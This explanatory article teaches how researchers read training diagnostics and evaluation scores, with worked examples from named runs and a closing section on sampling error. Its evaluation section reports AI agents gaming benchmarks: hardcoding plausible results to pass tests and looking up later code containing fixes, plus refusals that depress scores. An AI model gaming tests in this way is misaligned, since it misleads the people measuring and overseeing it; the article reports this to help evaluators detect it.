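# How researchers learn to read training diagnostics at a glance, and what changes when agents summarize the runs

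## What a training run records and what its reader decides

A machine-learning model acquires its abilities through training, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts the model to fit data. Researchers monitor graphs and numbers to judge whether training is going well. Experienced researchers can often quickly spot problems that a newcomer would miss. In some laboratories, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of work with little human direction) now launch and monitor the experiments, and researchers read the agents' summaries.

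A *training run* is one execution of a training program with fixed settings, from its first update until it finishes or is stopped. *Training diagnostics* are the measurements logged during and after the run: loss, gradient statistics, rewards and evaluation results.

### How training works

Language models are the easiest example. Given a stretch of text, the model must predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, most of which start out random. The training program feeds in real text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It then repeats the process with new text.

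The *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. For a language model it is usually the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

A model that predicted every token perfectly would have a loss of zero. One that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to all 65,536 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of ln 65,536, or about 11.1. At a loss of 2.9, the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one in eighteen. A *loss curve* plots the loss against training steps or data seen.

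The program processes the data in portions called *batches* and corrects the weights after each one. Each correction is a *step*. Batch sizes vary widely. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes six open language models, the largest of which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, in 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each.

To know which way to shift the weights, the program computes the *gradient*, a list with one entry per weight that gives how steeply the loss would change if that weight moved. In its simplest form the update is

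new weights = old weights − η · g

where g is the gradient and η the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the correction. Too high a rate makes training overshoot, and too low a rate makes it crawl. Teams commonly vary it on a schedule: the K2 Team began its largest model at a ten-thousandth of the peak rate and raised it over 4,500 steps. The *gradient norm* boils the whole list down to one figure for its size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Many programs also *clip* the gradient, shrinking it to a fixed maximum whenever the norm exceeds that limit. The norm on the screen normally comes from before the clipping, so it still records how large the gradient was.

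A falling loss on the training data may only mean that the model is memorizing that data. Researchers therefore set some data aside and compute a *validation loss* on it, alongside the *training loss*. They may also plot accuracy, the share of correct answers, which moves in jumps. Hugging Face's lesson *Understanding Learning Curves* explains this with a classifier that should output 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. If its output for a dog rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the loss falls, but the output still rounds to 0, so the accuracy stays flat.

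In *reinforcement learning*, which often follows the prediction stage, the model attempts a task, a checking procedure gives the outcome a score, called the *reward*, and the program updates the weights to favour what succeeded. The reader hopes to see the reward curve rise. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train models that work with search engines and simulated customers, among other things.

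Loss and reward are not enough to tell whether a model is good. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) points out that training on Wikipedia yields a lower loss than training on web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. So teams also run *evaluations*, which test the model on set tasks such as exam questions or programming problems and produce scores and transcripts of what it did.

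The program regularly saves a *checkpoint* for these tests and for recovery after a failure. The weights alone are not enough to resume training exactly where it stopped. Copes explains in *Pre-train and observe* that the file commonly also needs the state of the optimizer (the part of the program that turns gradients into updates), the position in the schedule, and the order of the data.

### One small run from start to finish

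Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a compact program for building a small chat model, makes a training run easy to watch. In *Pretraining Thread* on Hugging Face, the user burtenshaw posted the command and some of the output from a run of 21,400 steps with eight parallel processes, one per GPU.

In the first minute, the reader can check the loss and the speed. The loss should start near 11, the value if the model gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability, and drop fast. If it starts far higher, the code probably has a bug that more training won't fix. Each step takes about 0.48 seconds, so the whole run should take about two hours and fifty minutes. In its instructions for nanochat, NVIDIA tells users to watch only training loss, validation loss and throughput (tokens processed per second) on the dashboard.

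After nearly two hours, burtenshaw's screen showed step 14,218, two thirds of the way through the run. The loss was 2.885, then 2.874 and 2.880 over the next two steps. Differences of a hundredth between neighbouring steps mean nothing, because each step uses a different batch and some text is harder than other text, but a beginner might take the last figure for a setback. Throughput was steady at about 1.1 million tokens per second. The learning-rate multiplier was 1.00, which means that the planned reduction towards the end of the run had not begun. A reader seeing these figures would let the run continue.

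The last screen is a report, and *Build Karapathy's NanoCHAT from scratch Free Using AMD Credits* prints one for a model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens but on a single GPU, over 29 hours. The training program measured validation loss every 250 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000, and ran a set of benchmark tasks and printed sample sentences every 2,000. The final validation loss, 0.8169 bits per byte of text, was the lowest of the run, so the reader concludes that training ended properly. The benchmark score was 0.2100 by the estimate made during training and 0.2036 in an evaluation of the finished model, so the reader gives little weight to its second decimal.

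burtenshaw's run finished too, and its weights are public. But another user noticed that the shared log broke off after 860 steps, about 4 percent of the run. Anyone who came to it later could judge only that much.

Larger runs involve more monitoring. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, on 384 GPUs for nearly a month. During the run, the team also tracked the GPUs' temperature, memory use and workload, and had hardware alarms sent to its chat.

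### Continue, stop, change or investigate

*A System for Real-Time Interactive Analysis of Deep Learning Training* (Shah, Fernandez and Drucker, 2019) describes watching a run as making "a sequence of decisions guided by the incremental observations". At any moment the reader can let the run continue, stop it, change a setting, or investigate further.

Continuing the run is the usual choice, and it can be right even when the curve looks alarming. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports several *loss spikes*, or sudden rises in the loss, during the training of two biological models. The team did not intervene, and each time the loss recovered within a small number of steps. To check for hidden damage, the researchers compared checkpoints from before and after the spikes on validation data and found no meaningful difference.

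Stopping a run early makes most sense when many runs compete for the same machines. Shah and colleagues imagine a researcher with several dozen long jobs on rented GPUs. She could have recognized many of the jobs as poor much earlier and used the machines for something better. Stopping can also make sense when more training would not improve the model. Hugging Face's lesson includes a rule that ends training once the validation loss has failed to improve three times in a row.

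Changing a setting usually involves restarting from an earlier checkpoint. When the loss of Meta's OPT model diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and *OPT* (2022) reports that the job then recovered. Strictly, the changed setting begins a new run, though practitioners tend to call it the same one. Sometimes restarting is enough without changing a setting, but the team must decide how far back to go. The K2 Team had an automatic monitor that checked the loss every 30 minutes. If ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it relaunched training from the last checkpoint before the trouble. This failed near step 199,500 of the largest model's first phase, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 and most of the replays that got that far failed at almost the same step. Training got past that point only after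 restarting from step 196,000. The team had deliberately set no limit on the number of relaunches, because repeated failure at one step is the signal for an engineer to investigate and decide what to do.

Even investigating can require a restart. In another scenario from Shah and colleagues, a practitioner sees that the loss is not falling and wants to look at the gradients, but the program was not logging them. He has to stop it, add the measurement and start again, and what he then sees makes him want yet another measurement.

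### What a wrong decision costs

Compute is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. In *nanochat*, Willison (2025) relays Karpathy's suggestion to rent eight H100s, a common data-center GPU, for about $24 an hour, or $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, burtenshaw's 23 GPU-hours would cost about $70, so a mistake would waste little money.

Suppose a run with no checkpoints should take forty hours on eight GPUs, or 320 GPU-hours. Halfway through, the reader notices something odd. Letting a ruined run finish would waste the remaining 160 GPU-hours, while restarting a healthy one would throw away the 160 already used. Because the two losses are equal, stopping makes sense only if the run is more likely ruined than healthy.

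A sound checkpoint from one hour ago changes the sum. Returning to it after a false alarm costs 8 GPU-hours. Provided that the return would cure a real fault, and with p as the probability that there is one, going back pays whenever

p × 160 > (1 − p) × 8

that is, whenever p exceeds about 5 percent. A reader with recent checkpoints can afford to be jumpy. Teams have acted on this: *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes how developers lost much progress to restarts while training one model, and less on a second, a month later, after they had improved their software and shortened the interval between checkpoints.

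Checkpoints don't help when a fault was there from the first step, as happened with SmolLM3. About a trillion tokens in, the loss was still falling as expected, but evaluations showed the model doing worse than a smaller predecessor at the same point. The team traced the gap to an error in how the program set the initial weights, and restarted training from scratch. Hugging Face puts the reset and debugging at 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of the 276,480 that the main run took, or about $138,000 at the rental price above. Continuing would probably have been worse, since the team expected to end up with a model no better than the old one for almost twice the training cost.

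Counting GPU-hours leaves out people's time, including the nights when developers of large models often take turns on call. It also leaves out the results lost when someone stops a promising experiment for good. That loss may matter more in research, where many runs are meant to try out an idea. Without those results, the person who stopped the experiment may never find out that the decision was wrong.

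### Where the ability comes from, and what an agent changes

The early part of a run carries information about how it will end. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) reports on 23,788 runs in which a statistical model predicted the final accuracy from the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. The first epoch alone provided most of the predictive power. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of 682 public runs, concludes that the judgment a researcher applies before spending computing time is measurable and partly learnable, but that the log limits how good it can be. Some failures do not appear in the usual curves at all. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay recalls runs in which the loss was still falling and the gradient norm looked perfect while the quality of the model's text collapsed.

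Much less is known about how people learn to judge such a display quickly. Google's machine-learning course warns that loss curves are often hard to interpret, then asks learners to use their intuition on four exercises. Hugging Face's lesson says that an intuitive understanding comes with practice. Neither explains what practice changes in the reader, how much is needed, or when to trust the resulting intuition. No study seems to have compared how researchers with different amounts of experience read real curves, so much of the evidence has to come from other professions in which people learn to read complex displays.

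The other question is what happens when researchers no longer look at the display themselves. If an agent watches the run and gives them a few paragraphs and a final score, somebody has to know what those paragraphs leave out, and whether researchers who read only summaries can learn to read curves or keep that skill if they already have it.

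## What experienced readers look for in loss curves and gradient statistics

An experienced reader knows roughly what the loss curve should look like at each point in a run. A language model's loss usually falls steeply, then declines slowly for a long time with some noise, and finally dips as the learning rate comes down. Most warning signs are departures from this shape. Each has several possible causes, so the reader also has to know which further measurement would distinguish between those causes.

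### The first minutes

The starting loss is the one point on the curve that a reader can calculate beforehand. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it should be ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A start at 30 usually means that the initial weights are too large, so the model assigns high probability to random tokens, which raises the loss when they are wrong. A start at 86.6 is eight times the expected value, which suggests that the program splits each batch into eight parts and adds their losses without averaging. If the loss starts at 3, the program may have loaded trained weights, or it may be counting empty positions as zeros in the average. Computing the loss on one batch before the first update can catch all of these problems.

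A loss curve that starts flat is often harmless. During *warmup*, when the learning rate is still climbing from near zero, the updates are too small to change the loss much, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* warns that a flat stretch there need not mean that training has converged. Plotting the learning rate under the loss usually shows whether warmup is the cause. If the loss stays flat after the rate has risen, a common test is to train repeatedly on one tiny batch, because a working program can memorize a few sentences and bring their loss close to zero. If it can't, the gradients may not be reaching the weights. If it can, but still learns nothing from the full dataset, researchers suspect the data.

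*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports early spikes and plateaus when warmup is shorter or the peak learning rate is higher. It attributes them to the loss changing very sharply around the initial weights, so that only small steps are safe there.

### Spikes and divergence

A simple case shows why large steps are dangerous. Take a single weight x with a loss of ½cx², a valley whose floor is at zero and whose walls get steeper as the curvature c grows. The gradient is cx, so one step with learning rate η moves the weight to

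x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

When ηc is below 2, each step brings the weight closer to the minimum. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, so the next step is larger and the loss grows without limit. Practitioners call this *divergence*.

A loss spike can end without intervention if the loss valley is flatter elsewhere. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) demonstrates this with two weights and a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², and at a learning rate of 0.95, steps are stable only where this curvature is below 2/0.95, or about 2.11. When training starts where the curvature is higher, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, but the overshoot moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, and they settle. Above a second, higher threshold, training diverges. Nobody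 has established whether spikes in large runs arise this way.

The same progression also appears in real models. *KiteNorm* (2026) compares models with 1.3 billion weights at several learning rates. The standard design spiked at 0.001 and 0.002 and diverged at 0.005, while a modified design had no spikes at any rate tested. A high learning rate is therefore a reasonable first thing to check when a run spikes, but the rate a model can tolerate depends on its design.

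To judge whether a run has recovered from a spike, the reader extends the curve from before the spike and checks whether the loss returns to it. If the loss comes down but settles above that line, the run has lost some progress. Readers need this test often because spikes are common. The final histories of the main pre-training runs in *K2-Horizon* contain 977 spike episodes, and about half of them fall after the first 40 percent of a run, so a run that starts smoothly can still spike later.

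Repeating a run can narrow down the cause of a loss spike. *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding* describes training a one-billion-weight model without position encoding, the component that marks the order of the tokens. The loss spiked and never recovered. The experimenter suspected an unlucky start or a bad batch and repeated the run with a new random seed, but the loss spiked again at about the same point in training. Runs with even a little position encoding were far more stable. This suggests that the lack of position encoding caused the spikes, though four runs are a small sample.

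Some loss spikes affect the reported metric but not the model. The PyTorch project showed a run that survived 1,200 machine failures, and its loss curve has many small spikes of this kind, each from a worker that was recovering and not taking part in training. A jump right after a restart may instead mean that some training state wasn't restored. In the forum post *Loss spike when resuming from FSDP SHARDED_STATE_DICT checkpoint*, a user saw the loss jump after resuming from one checkpoint format but not from another, and wondered whether the first had lost the optimizer's state.

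### Slower changes

Towards the end of a run, the loss often drops faster as the learning rate falls, because smaller steps let the weights settle closer to a minimum instead of bouncing around it. Teams often switch to better data at the same time, which makes it easy to credit the data with the whole improvement. A second run with the old data and the same schedule would separate the two effects. Comparing a run in mid-schedule with one that has finished its decay is also misleading, because the first has not yet had the full benefit of the lower learning rate.

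A loss that rises while the learning rate falls is strange. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, saw this while training its eight-billion-parameter model. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* recounts how the team could see the fault in the loss curve but had to log the norms of the weights to locate it in the output layer, where the norms had grown very large. A small penalty called *z-loss*, which discourages extreme values in that layer, stopped the rise in a quick test and then in the full continuation.

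When the validation loss levels off or rises while the training loss keeps falling, the usual reading is that the model is memorizing. But a gap can also open because the training data have become easier or harder. Near step 190,000 of Marin's later run, a model with 32 billion weights, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there while the validation loss held steady. Such a shift is normal after a change of data, and Marin had made none. The team already had doubts about its shuffling method, which chose the item for position x by the formula

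p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

where N is the number of items and a and b are fixed whole numbers. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, which looks mixed. With a = 1, the data come out in their original order. More generally, a very small or very large a can keep similar documents together for long stretches. The team switched to a better shuffle, restarted from step 160,000, and the shift disappeared. It had caught the fault by eye, by comparing two curves from the same run.

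Poor shuffling can also produce regular ripples in the loss as training moves from one kind of text to another. Experienced readers measure the period of the ripples. If it matches one pass through the data, or the length of a file or block, data order is the likely cause, and reshuffling should break the pattern. Heavy smoothing of the plot can hide these ripples.

A loss can also be too low. One classic bug lets a language model see the token it should predict. The loss plunges because the model copies the answer, but in real use there is no answer to copy, so the model writes nonsense. In *Sudden Loss Drop and Poor Performance During Model Training*, a user reports that both training and evaluation loss fell dramatically in the first epoch, yet the model did badly when tested. Validation loss won't reveal the bug if it is computed with the same faulty code. It can also mislead when the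 validation text resembles the training text. *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with the OpenAI team that trained the model, records the team's worry that changes that only improve memorization would then seem to make the model smarter. The team's favourite test text was OpenAI's internal code, which they knew was not on the public internet.

### The size of gradients and updates

The gradient norm can give earlier notice of trouble than the loss. In Marin's 32-billion-weight run, the norm was typically about 0.2, and much higher values often came just before a spike. But the team had set clipping to act only above 1.0, so a gradient four times the usual size went through untouched. Clipping to a limit m replaces a larger gradient g with

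g · m / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the norm. With the limit at 0.2, a gradient of norm 0.8 keeps its direction and shrinks to a quarter of its size. A reader therefore has to know both the limit and what is normal for that particular run.

*CAST* (2026) counts gradient spikes in two ways, as norms above 1 and as norms more than twice the median of the preceding 100 steps. The second threshold adapts to each run. In the paper's comparison of training methods, one run had 75 of these relative spikes and a single gradient norm of 918.79. A plot scaled to fit that norm would flatten almost everything else.

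What moves the weights is the update, and its size depends on more than the gradient. Many programs use the Adam optimizer, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If every gradient doubled and stayed doubled, Adam's updates would soon be about as large as before. So readers also look at the *update-to-weight ratio*:

r = ‖change in the weights‖ / ‖weights‖

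Karpathy, in his Stanford course on neural networks, taught students to check the ratio of the norm of a layer's update to the norm of its weights. He suggests a ratio of about 1 in 1,000, so a layer whose weights have a norm of 50 would typically have an update with a norm of about 0.05. A much higher ratio suggests that the learning rate is too high, and a much lower one suggests that the layer is barely learning.

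The rule is rough. The ratio must be tiny early in warmup and shrink again as the learning rate decays, so a reader should judge it against the schedule. It also varies between layers, and an average over the whole model can hide one layer that has stopped learning. Weights that start at zero, as many do by design, have an enormous ratio at first, which is no cause for concern. The ratio is most useful for spotting a layer that differs from its neighbours or one that changes suddenly after being steady.

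### One flat curve with three causes

When the loss has almost stopped falling, the learning rate may be too high, so that the weights bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss surface without getting lower. It may also be too low, so that they move slowly down a steep wall. Or the weights may have reached a region where the loss surface is nearly flat. The curves can look the same in the first two cases, although the first calls for a lower learning rate and the second for a higher one.

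Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021), in *Cockpit*, illustrate the first two cases with a pair of runs whose loss curves are virtually identical. They propose measurements that separate the causes:

| Cause | Size of updates | Gradient norm | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Large | Usually large | Lower the rate |
| Learning rate too low | Small | Large | Raise the rate |
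| Plateau | Small | Small | Check the model's design and initial weights, or wait |

The pattern is clearest when updates are proportional to gradients. Adam blurs it, because it can make normal-sized updates from small gradients.

Faulty data can also slow learning. Schneider and colleagues give the example of images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255 when the training program expects 0 to 1. Common plotting software rescales the values automatically, so the two sets of images look identical on screen, but the problem is immediately visible in a histogram of the gradients. A researcher may therefore recognize a slow loss curve at a glance and still have to look elsewhere for the cause.

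### Reward, entropy and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts that it learns from, and a rising reward can hide what those attempts have become. Readers therefore watch two other quantities beside it. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The *KL divergence* measures how far the model's probabilities p have moved from those of a reference model q, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began:

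KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the reference model gives two tokens equal chances, its entropy is 0.69. If training shifts the chances to 99 and 1 percent, the entropy falls to 0.06 and the KL divergence rises from zero to 0.64.

In a healthy run, the reward typically climbs while the entropy drifts down and the KL divergence grows gradually, as the model comes to favor what works. If the reward climbs and the KL divergence rises sharply, the model may have found a way to pass the checks without doing the task, which is a reason to read the transcripts. If the entropy falls towards zero while the reward stalls, the model is probably making nearly the same attempt every time. Many methods train the model by comparing the rewards of several attempts at one question, so it learns nothing from identical attempts. If the entropy rises and the reward falls, the output may be becoming incoherent, often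 because earlier updates were too large.

These are practitioners' rules of thumb, with no universal thresholds. Successful runs also lose entropy and move away from their reference model. Reward curves are much noisier than loss curves, so the reader usually has to wait longer to tell whether a change is meaningful.

### How teams traced faults in real runs

In a well-known account from 2022, the loss of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, spiked repeatedly despite gradient clipping. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes how the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped some data. The spikes came from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the weights, not from bad text alone. When the team fed the same batches to the model from a different checkpoint, no spike appeared.

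When its loss diverged, Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, using a second signal to decide which one. Its program multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor to keep very small gradients from being rounded to zero in low-precision arithmetic. The team noticed that this factor collapsed towards zero around the time of a divergence, and it chose checkpoints from before the collapse. In both projects, people saw the problem in the loss, then worked out a response by comparing signals and repeating parts of the run.

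**Marin 32B.** Marin's 2025 run is one of the best documented recent cases of loss spikes. The team scaled up a recipe that had been stable at 8 billion parameters. The loss fell as expected but spiked more often than before, and a team member posted the plot. Marin reports that some outside readers called the run doomed, others hedged, and some trusted people said privately that it was probably fine. The team continued training because the loss recovered quickly after each spike and its overall path seemed unaffected.

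In the run described in Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the engineers first suspected oversized gradients. At about step 56,400 they cut the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2, but the spikes continued. They then found that the update size jumped before the gradient norm did. From about step 72,200 they limited any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above its recent average, and later they had the program skip such steps. This may have made the spikes milder, but the engineers then accidentally left the update limit off for a few thousand steps, which makes its effect harder to judge. The spikes became persistent at around step 70,000, and by step 80,000 no filter could contain them.

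The team next suspected the optimizer's stored state. They rebuilt it from the last good checkpoint, and the run was stable for a few thousand steps before the problem returned. A different optimizer also produced spikes, and its loss eventually began to climb. The team then turned to the model itself and added *QK-Norm*, which rescales the vectors a model compares to determine which earlier tokens matter, so that their products can't grow too large. The loss jumped once and recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. The team had also introduced a new warmup of 1,000 steps, so the test didn't fully isolate the effect of QK-Norm, but two earlier restarts without it had failed. People had spotted the problem by eye, but they found the cause only after several remedies failed.

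Hugging Face describes a faster diagnosis, made while preparing for the main SmolLM3 run. The team replaced the program that feeds in the data, and the loss curve became noisier. The noise reminded someone of a bug from a few years before, in which the program had shuffled documents but not the sequences within a batch, so the engineers checked the new code. They found that it read each document straight through, which meant one long, low-quality file of computer code could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the sequences in advance and the curve became smooth. This is about as close as the public accounts come to showing an expert recognize a problem at a glance.

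The faulty initial weights that later forced the SmolLM3 team to start over affected the loss, but no one could have recognized this without a sound run for comparison. Only the comparison with the smaller SmolLM2 exposed a gap. The team had already tested its changes to the design and data, but not the effect of splitting each layer across two GPUs, which was also new in SmolLM3. It trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version had a consistently higher loss. Both GPUs had been using the same random seed, which gave the two parts of each layer correlated initial weights. The engineers found and fixed the error within a day of noticing the gap.

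A bad evaluation doesn't prove that a model has a lasting fault. While a smaller K2-Horizon model was training, its scores on two benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint, with no spike in the loss. By the next checkpoint, both scores had risen above their earlier levels.

ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* summarizes the OpenAI team's account of a bug in PyTorch's function for adding numbers, which appeared rarely but consistently throughout the run. The engineers recalled chasing several symptoms that seemed unrelated and voting on the most likely cause. The addition function got few votes because experience had taught them to trust it, and so many people use it that a bug there seemed improbable. Fixing the bug removed the other symptoms as well. The team had been tracking many statistics besides the loss, and kept investigating a fault that was rare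 enough to dismiss.

### Rules and internal signals

Some signs take no experience to spot, because a program can test for them. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) starts from the finding that most bugs in these programs don't cause a crash, so the program finishes but produces a worse model than it should. The paper's tool, TheDeepChecker, tests whether training has the properties it should have before, during and after the run. It was evaluated on programs with deliberately planted faults and on 20 real faulty programs, ten from Stack Overflow and ten from GitHub. It detected unstable learning more accurately than the built-in rules of Amazon's SageMaker Debugger and covered more kinds of bug.

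Rules work best where there is a known right answer, as with the starting loss, but for spikes somebody has to choose a threshold. The K2 Team's detector measures the height of a spike as a multiple of the loss's normal scatter and uses a threshold of five. It found twelve episodes in the later training stages of the largest model. Ten scored below six, so a threshold of six would have left only two. Marin's filter was far more sensitive, with a threshold of two standard deviations. If update sizes followed a bell curve, about one healthy step in 44 would exceed that limit. Detecting a spike also doesn't show whether the data, the learning rate or the design caused it. Predicting failure is harder still, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* found no method that reliably flagged failing runs in advance.

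Other monitors track what happens inside the model. *Mixture-of-experts* models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a *router* chooses a few of them for each token. *No Second Run* (2026) reports on a large run in which the imbalance between experts in one layer rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, well before benchmark scores levelled off. The project used such signals to trace anomalies to particular code or settings.

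Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, tested how early a known fault becomes visible. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with eight billion weights and deliberately reduced the numerical precision of one calculation in its attention layers. Errors of this kind push the weights repeatedly in the same few directions. The researchers therefore examined how the weights had changed over the previous 500 steps, and computed the *stable rank* of that change:

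stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Each σ gives the strength of the change along one direction, with σ₁ the largest. The stable rank is 10 if ten directions are equally strong and close to 1 if one dominates.

In the run with the worst fault, the loss began rising at around step 19,000. At step 15,000 the loss and gradient norm were still falling and accuracy on a benchmark was still improving, so the run would have looked healthy on the ordinary display. But the stable rank of the recent weight changes had already fallen to 51 percent of its value in a sound run. The overall size of the changes was 104 percent of normal, so the update-to-weight ratio probably wouldn't have revealed the fault either.

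Huang and colleagues also monitored the entropy of the router's choices, which at that step differed from the sound run's by less than 0.6 percent. Changes to the router's settings affected its entropy much more than they affected the attention signals. Monitoring both could therefore help an engineer decide which part of the model to inspect.

The researchers knew which fault they had planted and could compare the faulty run with an otherwise identical healthy one. They needed that comparison because the changes in a healthy run can also concentrate in a few directions. A laboratory training its largest model so far has no healthy run of the same size for comparison.

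## What experienced readers look for in evaluation results

An evaluation score of 80 percent on a test of 200 questions summarizes 200 transcripts, one for each question. It looks simpler than a loss curve because it is a single number, listed in a table with scores for other tests and models. Two models can both score 80 percent for completely different reasons, and the table doesn't show those reasons.

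The transcripts are often too long to read in full. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in 21,730 attempts at tasks such as fixing software and handling airline bookings. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 each, roughly the length of a novel. Experienced readers therefore start with what they can check from the table and a few transcripts.

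### Quick checks

On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses gets about 25 percent. A score near 25 percent may mean that the model has learned nothing the test measures. A score of 10 percent is stranger, because guessing would almost never score that low on 200 questions. The most likely explanation is a bug, such as a scoring program that looks for the answer in the wrong place.

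The chance level is harder to know when a test doesn't list answer options. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, examined CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Many of its questions ask for a color or an axis label and have only a few plausible answers. Some models correctly reported a p-value as "<0.05" without doing the task, because that figure is so common in papers.

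A low score can also come from a fault in the program that marks the answers. CORE-Bench rejected "light blue" as the color of one line because the expected answer was "blue". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list two larger cases in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17 percent underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on CORE-Bench, and a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading ten answers that the program marked wrong will often expose this kind of fault.

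Those ten answers may also include refusals. Mohl and colleagues describe a UK AI Security Institute audit of 6,390 transcripts in which one model refused roughly 30 percent of the tasks. The scoring program counts a refusal as a failure, so a model that refuses 30 percent of the tasks and solves 60 percent of the rest will score 42 percent. A reader who sees only that score will underestimate what the model can do.

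High scores need checking too, because the model may have seen the test items during training, which is hard to prove. In one cybersecurity task, an agent wrote that an application's secret key "is known to be 'Dtale'" and used it without looking it up. The human grader couldn't decide whether this was a leaked answer or fair use of public knowledge. A common check is to compare scores on items published before and after the model's training data were collected.

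A jump on one benchmark alone is suspicious because a real improvement in, say, programming should show up on several programming tests. Leaked test items, a change to the prompt, or luck could explain it. In a table of 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Finally, an agent may get the score without doing the task. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents write plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own logs for cheating, including on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Some agents had looked up later versions of the code, which already contained the fix. CAISI found that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.1 percent of the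 SWE-bench logs and 0.3 percent of those from Cybench, a cybersecurity test. That much cheating would hardly change a score. But CAISI also cites a case in which performance fell by about 15 percent after researchers blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, so readers need to know whether agents cheated and how often.

### Sampling error

A test of 200 questions is a sample from all the questions its designers could have asked. The *standard error* estimates how far the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. When each answer is either right or wrong, it is

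SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 80 percent on 200 questions, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 74.5 to 85.5 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

For two independent results of this kind, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4.0 points. A 5-point gap is only 1.25 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The usual significance test would require a gap of about 8 points, or about 500 questions per model for a gap of 5 points.

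This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different exams. Usually they answer the same questions, and both tend to get the easy ones right, so a reader can learn more by comparing them question by question. For each question, let d be model B's score minus model A's, which is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the average difference is

SE = √(Var(d)/n)

Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions. Only B is right on 12, only A is right on 2, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 186. B leads by 5 points with a standard error of 1.8 points, which is good evidence that B is better. If instead only B is right on 35 questions and only A is right on 25, B still leads by 5 points, but the standard error is 3.9 points and the lead could easily be luck.

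Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made this comparison for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many evaluations, the paired standard error was about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. In the example above, that would be 2.8 points, so a 5-point gap would still fall just short of the 5.5 points needed.

Some of the remaining noise arises because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. Wang calculates the smallest difference that would count as significant on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for models that solve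 about half of them. It is 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

Teams often plot an evaluation score against training steps, and readers used to loss curves can be too quick to conclude that a run that leads at every checkpoint is better. Every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, so the plot doesn't show the error that comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, two runs started from the same checkpoint, and one stayed ahead on SWE-bench Verified throughout. With one answer per question, the paired gap was only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, so the plot gave the right impression in this case.

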